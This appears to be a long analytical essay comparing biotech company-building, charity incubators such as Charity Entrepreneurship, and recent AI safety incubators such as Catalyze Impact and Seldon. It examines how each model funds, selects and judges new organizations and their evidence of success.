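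Flagship doesn't publish its overall returns. *Flagship, Orbimed, ARCH, Alta top list of high-performing biotech venture capital firms* (Sheridan, 2021) cites public records showing that the firm's 2012 fund was on track to pay investors 15 times their money, when investors usually hope for two or three times. But that fund held shares in Moderna, and the records date from the pandemic, when Moderna's value was soaring. The fund's success therefore doesn't show that Flagship's process reliably produces good companies.

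5AM Ventures, an investment firm that also creates companies, founded Nido Biosciences in 2020 through its incubator, the 4:59 Initiative, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuro biotech Nido closes after phase 2 study fails to move needle*. Flagship finances its companies alone until they spin out, and prefers technologies that could lead to many drugs. Nido, by contrast, had announced $109 million in funding by 2023, with the drug company Eli Lilly among its investors. It had a method for finding drug targets and a second program, but it relied mainly on one drug for Kennedy's disease, which gradually weakens the muscles. After five years of work, a mid-stage trial gave a fairly clear answer that the drug was disappointing, and Nido announced that it would close in early 2026.

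### Clinical trials as milestones

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests whether it is safe and at what dose. Phase 2 tests for signs that it works in patients with the disease. Phase 3 compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo in a larger group. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell it. Before each trial, the company names an endpoint, which is the result it will measure, such as how long patients live before their cancer grows.

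A biotech company designs and pays for its drug's trial, but it can't decide by itself that the drug has passed. IO Biotech, a Danish company, tested a cancer vaccine in phase 3 against Keytruda, an established drug. The vaccine narrowly missed statistical significance. IO still hoped for approval, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised it not to apply. The company then halved its staff, planned another trial and filed for bankruptcy in March 2026 (Fierce Biotech, *Still reeling from FDA refusal, IO Biotech surrenders to bankruptcy*). An AI safety group in the same position could have published the result as promising and asked its donors for more money.

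Georgiadis puts the average chance of success in trials at 7% for small molecules, the kind of drug that usually comes as a pill. Her company promises to improve those odds, so she has a reason to stress how bad they are. A 7% success rate is equivalent to about 41% of drugs passing each of the three phases (0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.07). Phase 2 is usually the hardest, because it is often the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, coming after animal studies and a safety trial.

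Each phase also costs more than the one before. Generate set aside $300 million to complete two phase 3 trials of an asthma drug in about 1,600 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Behind Generate's 'feverish' race to raise $400M IPO while window remains open*. That expense gives a company and its investors good reason to take a weak phase 2 result seriously.

Passing a trial doesn't guarantee funding for the next step. BioSpace's *6 biotechs that called it quits in Q1* (2026) covers both Faraday Pharmaceuticals, which closed after its drug failed in phase 3, and Lyra Therapeutics. Lyra had positive phase 3 results for a sinus treatment in June 2025 but stopped developing it in January 2026, apparently because it lacked the money to continue. Lyra's case is an example of the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe.

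Money returned to biotech in 2026, mostly for companies that already had good evidence. By June, 12 drug startups had raised more than $4.1 billion by going public (Wu, 2026, *Parabilis sets a record with a $670M biotech IPO*). In Massachusetts, where much of the industry is based, companies raised $3.45 billion from venture investors in the first half of the year, up from $2.75 billion a year earlier. Ten deals accounted for almost half of that total, and first-time funding fell, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Life Sciences Jobs Fall in Mass. for First Time in 20 Years*. Funding slowed for young companies with the "riskiest science" (Wu, 2026, *Young startups miss out on biotech venture funding rebound, MassBio says*).

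Adecto Pharmaceuticals, a small cancer company, was one of four Massachusetts biotechs that closed or began closing in the first 11 months of 2026. BioSpace's *11 Massachusetts biotechs will axe at least 50% of their workforces* (2026) quotes Adecto's chief executive, who blamed investors' reluctance to back new drug targets before a trial in patients. Adecto needed investors' money to run that trial.

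### Companies with only one drug

A company with only one drug has nothing else to work on if it drops that drug, which can make it hard to stop even after a clear trial result. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared how young and established companies handled cancer drugs in trials. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from phase 1 to phase 2, but their drugs did worse in phase 2 and were less likely to reach phase 3. This suggests that the young companies had advanced weak drugs that an established company would have dropped.

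Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers are reluctant to give up their only promising drug, and that cash lets them keep developing it against their shareholders' interests. Managers with several drugs in development can drop one and move its staff and budget to another. Small companies might also have worse drugs, perhaps because large companies buy the best ones, but that does not readily explain why the pattern was stronger among young companies with a lot of cash.

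Suppose a phase 2 trial costs $20 million and the drug has a 5% chance of being worth $200 million. The drug is worth $10 million on average, so shareholders would lose an average of $10 million by paying for the trial. But a manager who cancels the trial will probably have to close the company, while continuing means keeping the job for another two years and having a small chance of being credited with a successful drug.

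A safety organization built around one research agenda has the same problem, and it has no shareholders who would want the remaining money back. If an interpretability tool gives poor early results, the founders can improve the method, change the test or try a larger model, any of which could be sensible. Donors will find it hard to tell whether the founders have good reason to continue or are just unwilling to stop.

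This finding also complicates the case for paying research groups in advance, since extra cash can keep a bad idea going. An organization with two or three agendas would be in a better position if its staff could move between them and its donors let it move money too. Flagship does something similar across its ProtoCos. However, a larger organization needs more management, and founders with one excellent idea may not want to join it.

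### Why companies avoid slow questions

Even a company that stops bad projects promptly may choose the wrong projects to begin with. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) argues that private companies do too little research on treatments that take a long time to prove. A company usually patents a drug before testing it in people, and a patent normally lasts 20 years from the application date. The company therefore has about 15 years to sell the drug without competition if testing takes 5 years, but only about 5 if testing takes 15. Investors also prefer to get their money back sooner.

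Cancer trials provide a way to test this argument. Showing that a drug extends the lives of patients with advanced cancer may take only a year or two. Trials for early-stage cancer take longer because those patients live much longer. Budish and his coauthors found that companies ran far more trials on cancers that kill quickly, and that publicly funded trials were less skewed toward them. This pattern alone doesn't prove that companies neglect slower cancers, because patients close to death may need new drugs more urgently.

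Blood cancers help separate the two explanations. Doctors can see in the blood and bone marrow whether a treatment is working, and regulators have long accepted such measurements, called surrogate endpoints, in place of survival. Companies did not favor the blood cancers that kill quickly. The comparison isn't a randomized experiment, and blood cancers differ from other cancers in other ways, but it suggests that an accepted early measure can attract research to problems that would otherwise take too long to study.

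AI safety also has questions that take a long time to answer, such as whether a method could control much more capable systems. If the field agreed on an early measure for such methods, more people might work on them. Medical researchers can check a surrogate endpoint by following patients to see whether those with better blood results live longer, but AI safety researchers have no set of past AI catastrophes against which to check a method's scores. Even a measure the field agreed on could therefore be misleading and draw many researchers into work that only looks useful.

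### Pisano's objection to the whole model

In *Science Business* (2006), Pisano argued that biotech had copied its organization from the software and computer chip industries, where it worked much better. University scientists patented discoveries, venture capitalists built small companies around the patents, and the companies sold shares or licenses to larger firms. Pisano thought this model suited drug research poorly for three reasons. The uncertainty lasts much longer than venture investors want to wait. Making a drug requires close cooperation between many kinds of experts, but the system spreads them across separate companies. And patents don't contain the practical knowledge that scientists gain by working together, so much of that knowledge is lost when a company fails or keeps its results secret.

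He supported the argument with the accounts of publicly traded biotech companies from the mid-1970s to 2004. Their combined revenue grew enormously, but profit stayed close to zero. Without Amgen, the largest and most profitable company, the group steadily lost money. The figures excluded private companies, most of which also lost money.

Defenders of the industry reasonably point out that a successful biotech company is often bought before it makes a profit, and its drug then earns money for the buyer. Celgene paid $7.2 billion in 2015 for Receptos, a former Flagship company, and Merck paid $11.5 billion for Acceleron Pharma in 2021. Investors in such companies can do very well even though the earnings never appear in the biotech industry's profit figures. Growing companies also spend heavily on research, which lowers their current profits to increase later ones. Patients can gain from a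 drug even if it never repays the investors who funded all the failures.

These replies weaken Pisano's evidence that the industry was a poor investment, but they don't address his criticism that small companies with short time horizons organize research badly. The findings on single-drug companies and slow trials both support that criticism.

Both sides can now cite Moderna. It spent about a decade on its technology before it had a product on the market, and its revenue in 2019 was $60 million. In 2021, it made a profit of $12.2 billion, mostly from its COVID-19 vaccine. Senator Elizabeth Warren has estimated that it received almost $10 billion from the US government. Private investors had evidently been willing to wait, but the company needed the pandemic and public money to become that profitable. Its revenue fell sharply when demand for the vaccine dropped. The industry's results still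 depended heavily on a single company, as they had with Amgen.

Flagship meets some of Pisano's objections by keeping the scientists, managers and money in one institution, where staff can learn from earlier projects. Pisano, who had written a Harvard case study about Flagship, agreed in a 2019 conversation with Afeyan that ordinary venture capital creates conflicts, because investors spread their risks over many companies while each founder is tied to one. But Flagship raises its money in successive funds with limited lives, and Afeyan acknowledges that it has no permanent capital. Its companies therefore still have to attract outside investors within a few years.

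### What a safety organization would have to do without

Patents preserve part of a drug company's value when it fails. Omega, a Flagship startup, was heading for bankruptcy but had a deal with Novo Nordisk to develop an obesity drug. BioPharma Dive reports that another Flagship startup offered to take over the deal in exchange for $8 million of Omega's debt, and that Flagship planned its own bid for the obesity program. An AI safety group that closes usually leaves papers and code that anyone can use without a license. This helps other researchers, but the donor gets nothing back to spend on the next group.

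Owning the science also encourages secrecy. By 2023, Tessera had published no peer-reviewed evidence that it had solved the gene-editing problem it was working on, and some scientists accused it of using another laboratory's technique. Its founding chief executive denied this but wouldn't describe Tessera's method because competitors might learn from it. A safety organization that kept its methods secret would be asking governments and AI companies to trust claims they couldn't check. A safety group may need to keep a method secret when the method reveals how to misuse a model, but it rarely has a commercial reason to do so.

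Large companies that buy or invest in drug startups also have a reason to check the science, because they would lose money if it was wrong. That reason was strong for Regeneron, which put $150 million into Tessera. An AI company that adopts a safety group's method has more reason to check whether the method is cheap and easy to use than whether it prevents a disaster, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on the public.

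AI safety groups have no endpoint set by a regulator, which is probably the hardest difference from biotech to make up for. IO Biotech had to accept that its vaccine had missed a target the company had named in advance, and that the FDA would not approve it on that evidence. No regulator has defined a comparable target for testing a theory of how future AI systems might deceive people. If a safety group's experiment fails, the group can therefore say that it measured the wrong thing, and neither the group nor its donors may be able to tell whether that is true.

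## Nonprofit founding programs in charity and in research

Charity incubators have to judge new organizations without a regulator to set an endpoint or buyers to set a price. Charity Entrepreneurship relies on estimates of cost per result, such as dollars per life saved. It has founded more than 50 charities this way, mostly in global health and animal welfare. Three other programs tried to start research groups, or organizations concerned with the distant future, without such estimates. Two closed within about a year, and the third helped start OpenAI.

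### How Charity Entrepreneurship founds a charity

Ambitious Impact (AIM), a nonprofit in London, runs the program, and its researchers usually choose the ideas before founders are selected. In its annual report, Charity Entrepreneurship (2025) describes a research round that narrowed about 240 ideas in global health and development to four. A round on farmed animals narrowed about 130 ideas to three. The researchers look for ideas that are highly cost-effective and ready to launch. They also recheck old recommendations, including a plan for improving hospitals' oxygen supplies that they revisited in 2024 and that founders then used to start the Oxygen Access Project.

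A recommendation doesn't guarantee that anyone will start the charity. All four ideas from the global health round had founders by the time of the report, but only one of the three animal ideas did.

Applicants fill in a form and complete test tasks, and AIM's staff choose 10 to 20 participants for each program from thousands of applications. In a 2024 call for applicants, AIM wrote that consultants, company founders, people from effective charities and recent graduates had all done well. For the September 2026 round, AIM closed applications on March 22 and promised decisions by June 8, a far slower process than Y Combinator's.

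The training lasts two months and takes place mostly online. Participants do small projects together, such as comparing possible interventions, estimating their cost-effectiveness or planning how to raise money. These projects teach people the work and let potential cofounders find out whether they work well together before committing to years in the same organization.

Near the end, participants write a proposal for their chosen idea, requesting a first grant of up to $200,000. AIM's staff comment on the proposals, but a network of about thirty individual donors provides the money. The four charities from the autumn 2024 cohort raised $647,000, an average of about $162,000 each. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Announcing four new charities!* (2025) reports a total of $696,000 for the four that launched that December.

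The charities then have to persuade other donors to fund them. In March 2025, AIM secured $500,000 a year for three years to support charities that are one to three years old. It is also considering a separate grantmaking team, so that the people who coach founders would not also decide whether those founders get more money.

### Who decides that a charity has succeeded

In early 2023, when the program had founded 23 charities, it published its own estimate of their progress in *After launch how are CE charities progressing*. The program estimated that 40% were at or above the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields. Another 40% were doing some good, but less of it or with less certainty. Every new charity starts in this group. The remaining 20% had closed or might close.

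One reader called these figures implausibly good. Another asked whether the judging was circular, since the program chooses ideas it expects to do a lot of good and then relies partly on the same research to rate the results. Joey Savoie, who led the program, agreed that this was a real concern for any organization that creates charities. He thought the answer was evaluation by outsiders with no reason to favor his program.

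Savoie also argued that charities should succeed more often than startups because they can succeed at a smaller size. A charity that spends $1 million a year and does twice as much good per dollar as the best existing ones would count as a success, but a company of that size would matter little to Y Combinator. He guessed that only about one in 25 of the program's charities had any significant chance of growing as large as the most successful startups. The 40% is therefore not comparable to the share of startups that make money for their investors.

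The best outside evidence comes from GiveWell, an American organization that researches health charities and directs donors' money to them. By March 2025, it had funded nine of AIM's charities, almost a fifth of the total, and five of them had received $7.5 million in new money within about a year. GiveWell does its own research and has nothing to gain from praising AIM. The rest have not necessarily failed, because many are new or work on animals, which GiveWell doesn't cover.

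Nobody seems to have evaluated the program as a whole. Giving What We Can states in *AIM* that it knows of no impact-focused evaluator that has done so. AIM has published a list of outside reviews of six of its older charities, but it chose the six itself, and about a quarter of the reviews it knows of are not public. AIM's trustees include graduates of the program, a cofounder and a former senior employee, who understand the work well but are not outsiders.

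There is no good count of closures either. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record* lists the charities by year and describes their successes, but doesn't give the number that have closed. One participant in an online discussion gave figures implying that about one in six had closed, and thought the rate should be twice as high. This participant argued that, two years after a cohort founds six charities, it would do more good to close the weakest two and move their staff and money to the strongest two. Another participant replied that founders may find it hard to stop when their funding is still growing, even if they know they aren't achieving much.

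AIM also publishes a simpler figure, that its charities have reached more than 47 million people. This proxy can be very misleading, because reaching people with a message matters only if they then do something differently. A commenter working in Uganda pointed out that anyone with $10,000 could reach a million people there with any message.

Even for the successful charities, it is hard to separate the effect of the program's help from the effect of selection, since the program accepts so few of its applicants. AIM says it doesn't yet fully understand why some of its charities do so much better than others. It nevertheless plans to found about 20 a year and believes the main limit is now a shortage of excellent founders.

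### What a cost estimate needs

Health researchers often measure harm in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For a charity that tries to change a law, a simple estimate of cost-effectiveness looks like this:

cost per DALY averted = money spent ÷ (chance of success × DALYs averted if it succeeds)

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which the program founded in 2020, persuaded Malawi's government to act on lead paint. The program estimated that this would avert the equivalent of 43,000 DALYs. If a charity spent $300,000 on a similar campaign with a 40% chance of the same result, the expected cost would be $300,000 ÷ (0.4 × 43,000), or about $17 per DALY. Someone who put the chance at 10% would get about $70. Comparing the two calculations would show that they differ only in how likely the government is thought to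 act.

AIM gives estimates like this for its newest charities, although the units vary:

| Charity | What it does | AIM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen Access Project | Improves hospitals' oxygen supplies | $2,500 per life saved |
| Respira Health | Provides digital rehabilitation for lung patients in India | $20 per DALY |
| Lead Research for Action | Studies where people in poorer countries are exposed to lead | $20 per DALY |
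| Institute for Development Innovation | Urges Indian states to spend welfare money better | Under $4 per DALY |
| ACTRA | Uses therapy to reduce crime in Latin America | 13–29 times as cost-effective as giving people cash |
| Scale Welfare | Improves conditions for farmed fish in Southeast Asia | 44.6 "suffering-adjusted days" averted per dollar |

These charities had barely started, so the figures are forecasts. But the forecasts can draw on a lot of earlier research. First Embrace, one of the four charities from December 2025, helps hospitals teach mothers to care for small newborns skin to skin, and it cites more than 20 randomized trials of this method. The founders still have to show that they can get hospitals to do it well, but not that the method saves lives.

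Lead Research for Action is closer to an AI safety organization, because its product is research. AIM can estimate the value of that research because scientists already know roughly how much harm lead does. The main uncertainty is whether the studies will find an important source of lead and whether a government will then act. For research on how future AI systems might deceive people, the harm is also uncertain, so the estimate would depend mostly on whose guess went into it.

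The Happier Lives Institute, another research group that the program founded, found an error in GiveWell's analysis of treating children for worms. Correcting it lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness by 10–30%. The institute had a different advantage, since GiveWell could check the correction and use it. A safety group whose work goes to one expert reader, such as a company's testing team, may get similar feedback, though the reader can confirm only that the analysis is right.

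### Companies, philanthropy and AI safety

AIM has twice moved away from causes where it could rely on health or animal welfare research. Its Founding to Give program recruited people to start ordinary companies and pledge to give away half of what they made from selling them. Participants spent 12 weeks finding cofounders and testing business ideas. AIM reports in an update that it ran two cohorts, received over 3,000 applications, chose 38 founders and launched 24 startups. Several founders later got into well-known accelerators, including Y Combinator.

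Each cohort cost about £260,000 in direct costs, or roughly £22,000 per startup. Before the program, the typical founder estimated a 65–75% chance of starting a company within three years even without it. The program probably made more difference to donations, because founders said they would otherwise have given away about 10% of the proceeds from a sale. If the pledge raises that to 50%, the extra donations cover a cohort's direct costs once its founders have made £650,000 from selling their companies. The 65–75% and 10% figures are the founders' own guesses, and founders may not donate all they pledged.

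AIM stopped the program anyway. It thought the best version would either serve hundreds of companies a year from somewhere like San Francisco or specialize in a single field, such as health care in India. Both would need contacts and skills that AIM lacks, so it decided to concentrate on nonprofits and look for someone else to run the companies program. One commenter on the update liked that such a program would have a clear result within two to five years. Money is a good measure of that result, but AIM had to decide whether to continue before the companies had had much time to succeed or fail.

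The second departure was a special round for June and July 2026 to found organizations that make philanthropy more effective. AIM planned to take about ten participants and launch three to five organizations. Because AIM had explored this area less, it also let experienced applicants bring their own ideas, and Savoie was to test AIM's ideas on a small scale before recommending any.

The value of such organizations is harder to measure than the amount of money they influence. AIM estimates that its training for grantmakers, who together control about $40 million a year, produced about $3 million in extra value through better decisions. That estimate requires guessing what the grantmakers would have funded otherwise and how much better their new choices are. A safety group that advises governments or AI companies would have the same difficulty measuring its impact.

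Charity Entrepreneurship doesn't usually work on AI safety. The annual report covers research rounds on animals, health, incomes and climate, but doesn't mention whether AIM considered AI safety or why it might have rejected it. In a discussion of AIM's charity ideas, *Lead batteries, differential learning and livelihoods*, one participant who takes AI very seriously couldn't think of many AI projects in global welfare that looked better than other AI projects. This is one person's opinion on a narrower question, so it doesn't establish why AIM hasn't worked on AI safety. Others, including Catalyze Impact, have since tried Charity Entrepreneurship's model in AI safety.

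### Y Combinator's research arm

Y Combinator once tried to support research that startups couldn't do. In *YC Research*, Sam Altman (2015), then Y Combinator's president, announced a nonprofit laboratory for work that takes a very long time, involves open-ended questions or produces technology that no single company should own. He wrote that it would be fine if some projects took 25 years. He gave $10 million of his own money and planned to begin with one group, then add others if it went well. Y Combinator would focus on the quality of researchers' work and would not reward them with pay or power for publishing many minor papers, though Altman didn't explain who would judge quality.

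Two months later, Y Combinator's *OpenAI* (2015) introduced OpenAI as the first group affiliated with the laboratory. Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015) reprints the launch statement, which names Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and lists the laboratory among several donors that had together committed $1 billion. The founding team included well-known engineers and scientists. OpenAI therefore started with far more money and experience than an incubator normally provides.

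The laboratory also took on a study of basic income and a group led by the computer scientist Alan Kay. For the basic income study, Y Combinator chose the question before inviting researchers to work on it, which is closer to how a charity incubator works.

In June 2020, Y Combinator wrote in a note added to Altman's announcement that it was no longer affiliated with the laboratory, which is now called OpenResearch. It praised the laboratory's work and said the projects had run independently for years. Y Combinator had concluded that it helps most when it works side by side with founders and researchers in its ordinary batches. The affiliation had lasted less than five years, but the research could continue without it because OpenResearch was a separate organization.

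OpenAI, the laboratory's first project, became one of the most powerful AI companies in the world, an extraordinary success by a startup investor's standards. That success is not evidence that the laboratory knew how to found organizations that reduce harm from AI. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether OpenAI has made it safer or more dangerous, and no measure from 2015 could settle the disagreement.

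### The longtermist entrepreneurship project

Longtermists believe that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority. From April 2020 to May 2021, Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan tested ways to start organizations with this aim, including ones that work on risks from AI and pandemics. The foundation Open Philanthropy granted them $680,000. They had spent about $300,000, including grants to participants, by the time the project closed.

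Their first large test was a part-time fellowship that gave ten people ten weeks to find an idea and perhaps a cofounder. It cost about $80,000 and took roughly 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time. One person dropped out, and the other nine formed seven teams, five of which had only one member. Five teams asked for money, and three received offers of $16,000 to $53,000. Only one team accepted, to research practical ways to protect people's lives and productivity, such as cleaner air and disaster preparation.

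The fellows rated the program highly. The funders were less impressed and wanted to fund short periods with frequent checks. The organizers later admitted that their enthusiasm for the fellows had made them overlook some weaknesses, and that they hadn't challenged the fellows enough about the limits of their expertise.

They then tried starting with ideas. They picked 15 from existing lists, found a respected adviser for each, and looked for someone to lead it. People were surprisingly willing to work on an idea that wasn't theirs. Of 50 candidates, about a quarter applied to be the founder. But only one idea reached the point where its adviser assessed candidates. Most of the ideas came with only a few paragraphs of explanation, and some advisers lost interest after discussing them in detail. In other cases, the next step turned out to be more research, or the founder would have needed long-term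 support that the project couldn't promise.

The organizers concluded that the field had few well-researched ideas and few people able to carry out ambitious ones. Over 250 people answered their surveys, but fewer than 25 of them had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. The organizers advised against a general "Y Combinator for longtermism" and recommended specialized incubators whose staff know one field well. They also thought these organizations could do serious harm if they went wrong, whereas a startup investor can lose only the money invested.

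A critic replied that a program meant to produce experienced founders shouldn't require experience, and that the people who started GiveWell had never founded anything like it before. The critic also thought the organizers worried too much about harm, and noted that Y Combinator had begun with a small pool of founders too. Another participant answered that the founders of Dropbox could become the world's experts on storing files online just by building the product, because nobody else had done it, but that people can't learn AI or biology that way and their mistakes may do more harm. This seems right for laboratory work on dangerous viruses, but less so for a training course or a small study of existing AI models, where a beginner's failure would mostly waste money.

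The project closed mainly because of staffing. One founder took another job, one went to graduate school, and the third didn't want to continue alone. They acknowledged that some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

### Refine

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran an incubator called Refine in 2022. It paid participants for three months to develop new research agendas in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Existing programs mostly paired newcomers with an established researcher, but Refine's organizer wanted people who would find very different approaches of their own. Another motive, according to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, was that newcomers working alone get almost no feedback on their ideas.

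Refine had five participants. Two ended up with their own research agendas, but Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* judges that neither was radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. The organizer scored this as zero out of five. He did not publish what the program cost.

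He blamed his own choices for the result. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups popular with people already interested in AI risk, so he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He had looked for people who wanted to start at once and could tolerate the strain of independent research, generate ideas and change their minds, but each participant was weak in at least one of these. He had also spent too much of the program on his own concepts, when participants needed an overview of existing research and needed to practice finding holes in it.

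By other measures, Refine went well. The participants published around 25 posts. All the participants said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Some outside researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. Refine would have looked like a success if the organizer had reported only these results, but he judged it against the demanding target he had set and called it a failure.

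One weakness of the target was that it measured an agenda's novelty but not its quality. Another researcher thought zero out of five was too harsh, because really new directions are rare and three months is very little time to find one. The organizer came to doubt the target because he thought that training people to find new approaches left the hardest questions to others, and that he would do more good by working on those questions directly. He ended the program after one cohort.

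### What the programs have in common

| Program | Ideas or founders first | How it chose founders | What could reveal a failing project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity Entrepreneurship | Ideas, after long research | Test tasks, then projects with possible cofounders | A high cost per result, or rejection by an outside evaluator |
| Founding to Give | Founders | Applications and a pledge to donate | No customers, investors or eventual sale |
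| Y Combinator's laboratory | Varied | OpenAI began with an established team | No agreed measure |
| Longtermist project | Founders, then ideas | Applications, then approaches to candidates | Funders' and advisers' judgment |
| Refine | Founders | Applications from people near the field | The organizer's judgment of whether an agenda was new |

AIM, the program with the best record, starts with ideas, but that approach doesn't always work. The longtermist project also started with ideas, and none of its 15 produced an organization. AIM may have done better because its researchers study an idea for months before offering it to anybody, and because they work in fields where other people have already run trials. An AI safety incubator could hire researchers to study its ideas first, but they wouldn't have twenty years of trials to draw on.

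Charity Entrepreneurship's way of pairing founders looks easier to copy, because people can learn whether they work well together on almost any project. AIM has not shown that its pairs last longer or achieve more than founders who paired up in other ways.

The four programs that stopped or split from their parent did so because of reasonable decisions about how to use people's time, not because someone had shown that their projects were useless. AIM wanted to concentrate on nonprofits, Y Combinator preferred its batches, the longtermist project ran out of willing staff, and Refine's organizer wanted to do research. These decisions provide very little evidence about how well the projects would have turned out.

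The numbers are also far too small to compare success rates. If each Refine participant had a 20% chance of finding a radically new agenda, five participants would still have produced none about a third of the time. The programs differed in length, money, field and staff as well as method, so even a large difference in their results would have several possible explanations. Their organizers' accounts are more useful as a list of mistakes to avoid, such as advertising only to people who already agree with one another, or treating participants' enthusiasm as evidence that they have found something worth funding.

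## AI safety incubators from 2024 to 2026

AI safety incubators are newer than Charity Entrepreneurship, so they have had less time to produce evidence. Four programs that started between 2024 and 2026 each borrow from a different model. Some of their graduates have raised money or sold products to AI companies, but no program has shown how many of these organizations would have existed without it. One graduate that looked like an early success closed about a year later.

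Catalyze Impact planned a program similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's. Seldon Labs runs an accelerator that invests for a return. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, pays people a salary while they test an idea, much as Flagship does, but takes no share of what they start (*Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, 2026). AI Safety Founders, a community for people starting AI safety organizations, set up a sprint for finding a cofounder, which one of its organizers describes in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026).

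| | Catalyze Impact | Seldon | GovAI residency | Co-founding sprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest model | Charity incubator | Accelerator | Venture studio | The pairing stage of a charity incubator |
| Who gets in | Individuals with technical or business skills, from over 200 applicants | 5–10 teams with a product to sell | People who want to start an organization or project | 30 individuals, many of them invited by email |
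| Length | About three months | January to April 2026 | 12 months | Two weeks |
| Money | A stipend on request, and meetings with donors | An investment at the start | A salary and about $150,000 | None announced |
| Ownership | None announced | A stake in each company | None | None announced |
| Reported results | 11 organizations; founders say it saved them 11 months | First batch raised over $10 million and sold to AI companies | Too early | 30 people recruited |

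### Catalyze Impact's plan and its pilot

In late 2023, Catalyze Impact proposed a three-month program for up to 20 people, including two months in London, with a budget of $635,000. Nearly half of the money would pay for participants' housing and stipends of about $2,400 a month. Researchers would apply with proposals for organizations, a panel of experts would judge the proposals, and people with business experience would join the researchers as cofounders. Catalyze copied Charity Entrepreneurship's practice of pairing founders and its use of a donor network, but relied on applicants for the ideas.

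Catalyze also wrote down its criteria for success. At least 30% of the organizations would each raise over $1 million within a year. Within two years, the organizations would produce good research, such as four papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Three in five participants would find a cofounder in the program and still be working with them four months after it ended.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, who also makes grants through Manifund, gave Catalyze $15,000. He noted that two of its three founders had little experience building organizations, and that there might not be enough strong researchers to found many groups at once. He advised running a cheap trial before a large program. Catalyze ended up doing something close to this for lack of money. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, half of what it had called the minimum for a reduced version of the program.

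The pilot began in November 2024. Participants first tested possible cofounders online by doing projects together. Each pair then decided whether to continue, and Catalyze decided whether to invite them to London for January.

Catalyze Impact introduced eleven organizations at the end:

| Organization | What it planned | Founders named | Funding sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Tests of whether AI systems can get around safeguards | 2 | $400,000 |
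| Unnamed company | Tools that automate AI safety research | 1 | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | A secure box that detects tampering with AI hardware | 1 | Up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Recordings of mouse brains, as a step toward copying a brain in software | 3 | No figure |
| More Light | Legal and security help for insiders at AI companies | 1 | $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | AI agents that do safety research | 1 | $100,000 |
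| Luthien | Software that limits the harm a hostile AI model could do | 1 | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | Research methods that AI adapts to each situation | 1 | $100,000–500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Tests of AI agents that run for days or weeks | 1 | $50,000–200,000 |
| Aintelope | Simulated agents with social instincts modeled on the brain | 2 | 475,000 (no currency given) |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for safety-minded staff at AI companies | 2 | $264,000 |

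Seven of the eleven named only one founder, which is surprising for a program designed around finding cofounders. Two had nearly the same idea, to automate safety research. A program that chose its ideas first would probably have noticed the overlap and put the founders of both on one team from the start.

### Where the eleven organizations went

At most nine of the original eleven organizations are still operating, because two merged and the combined organization stopped work in 2026. Luthien has the clearest record of progress. It raised nearly $190,000 from Catalyze's circle of donors within two months, and Seldon listed it among the companies pitching to investors in April 2026. Wiser Human had received $15,000 from the same circle by the time Catalyze reported on the pilot. A cofounder of the AI Leadership Collective told Catalyze that she had seed funding for an AI safety communications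 project, so she had apparently dropped or postponed the fellowships.

Much less information is available about the other six. In September 2025, Catalyze Impact wrote that its organizations "now work on challenges from AI control tooling to hardware security", but it did not describe the status of each one.

To meet the funding target, four of the eleven would have had to raise over $1 million each. When Catalyze reported on the pilot, the three it chose as promising examples had raised about $315,000 in total. This doesn't prove that the pilot failed, because they still had some months left and Catalyze had far less money than the plan assumed. But Catalyze reported participants' ratings of the program and did not discuss the targets again.

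Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research and Jacques Thibodeau, the founder of the unnamed company, merged their organizations to form Coordinal Research. Coordinal aimed to have its tools ready for safety researchers within three months. Catalyze listed it among the promising examples, and Mehta said at the time that he couldn't imagine it existing without the program.

Mehta's account of Coordinal Research's closure is the most informative evidence about any of these programs. In April 2025, a funder who had turned the founders down at Catalyze reversed the decision, and they raised $125,000 through a SAFE. More than half would go to computing and contractors, and the rest would cover two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months. After their grant applications failed, they joined 5050, a 13-week program in which the investment firm Fifty Years helps people turn research into startups.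 Mehta concluded there that investors would mostly pay for security software, and that a company could get strong funding only by giving up much of its safety goal.

The cofounders separated in October. Mehta had already parted from another partner during Catalyze, and he parted from a third in January 2026. He then spent about $30,000 on computing to run his AI agents on a set of research-engineering tasks, and tripled their average score in a month. A friend who tried his app couldn't work out how to use it. In April, the foundation Coefficient Giving rejected his proposed budget of $1 million for the next year, citing too little research experience. By then, AI companies had built several of his features into their own products.

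Mehta suggests that a grant too small for the work may be worse than none, because it keeps founders trying without giving them enough to succeed. His own figures partly contradict this, since the test that gave his clearest result cost about a quarter of the $125,000. He writes that he should have run it six to ten months earlier instead of building a platform. The American energy grants that helped companies most were also small, but they paid specifically for early testing. Coordinal could have used an early test as a milestone, and its funder could have asked for one.

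### Seldon's companies and what they owe it

Seldon works with companies that sell AI security and assurance, meaning tools and checks that show whether an AI system is safe to use. Its partners help founders choose a problem, find early customers and raise money. Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*, is an adviser.

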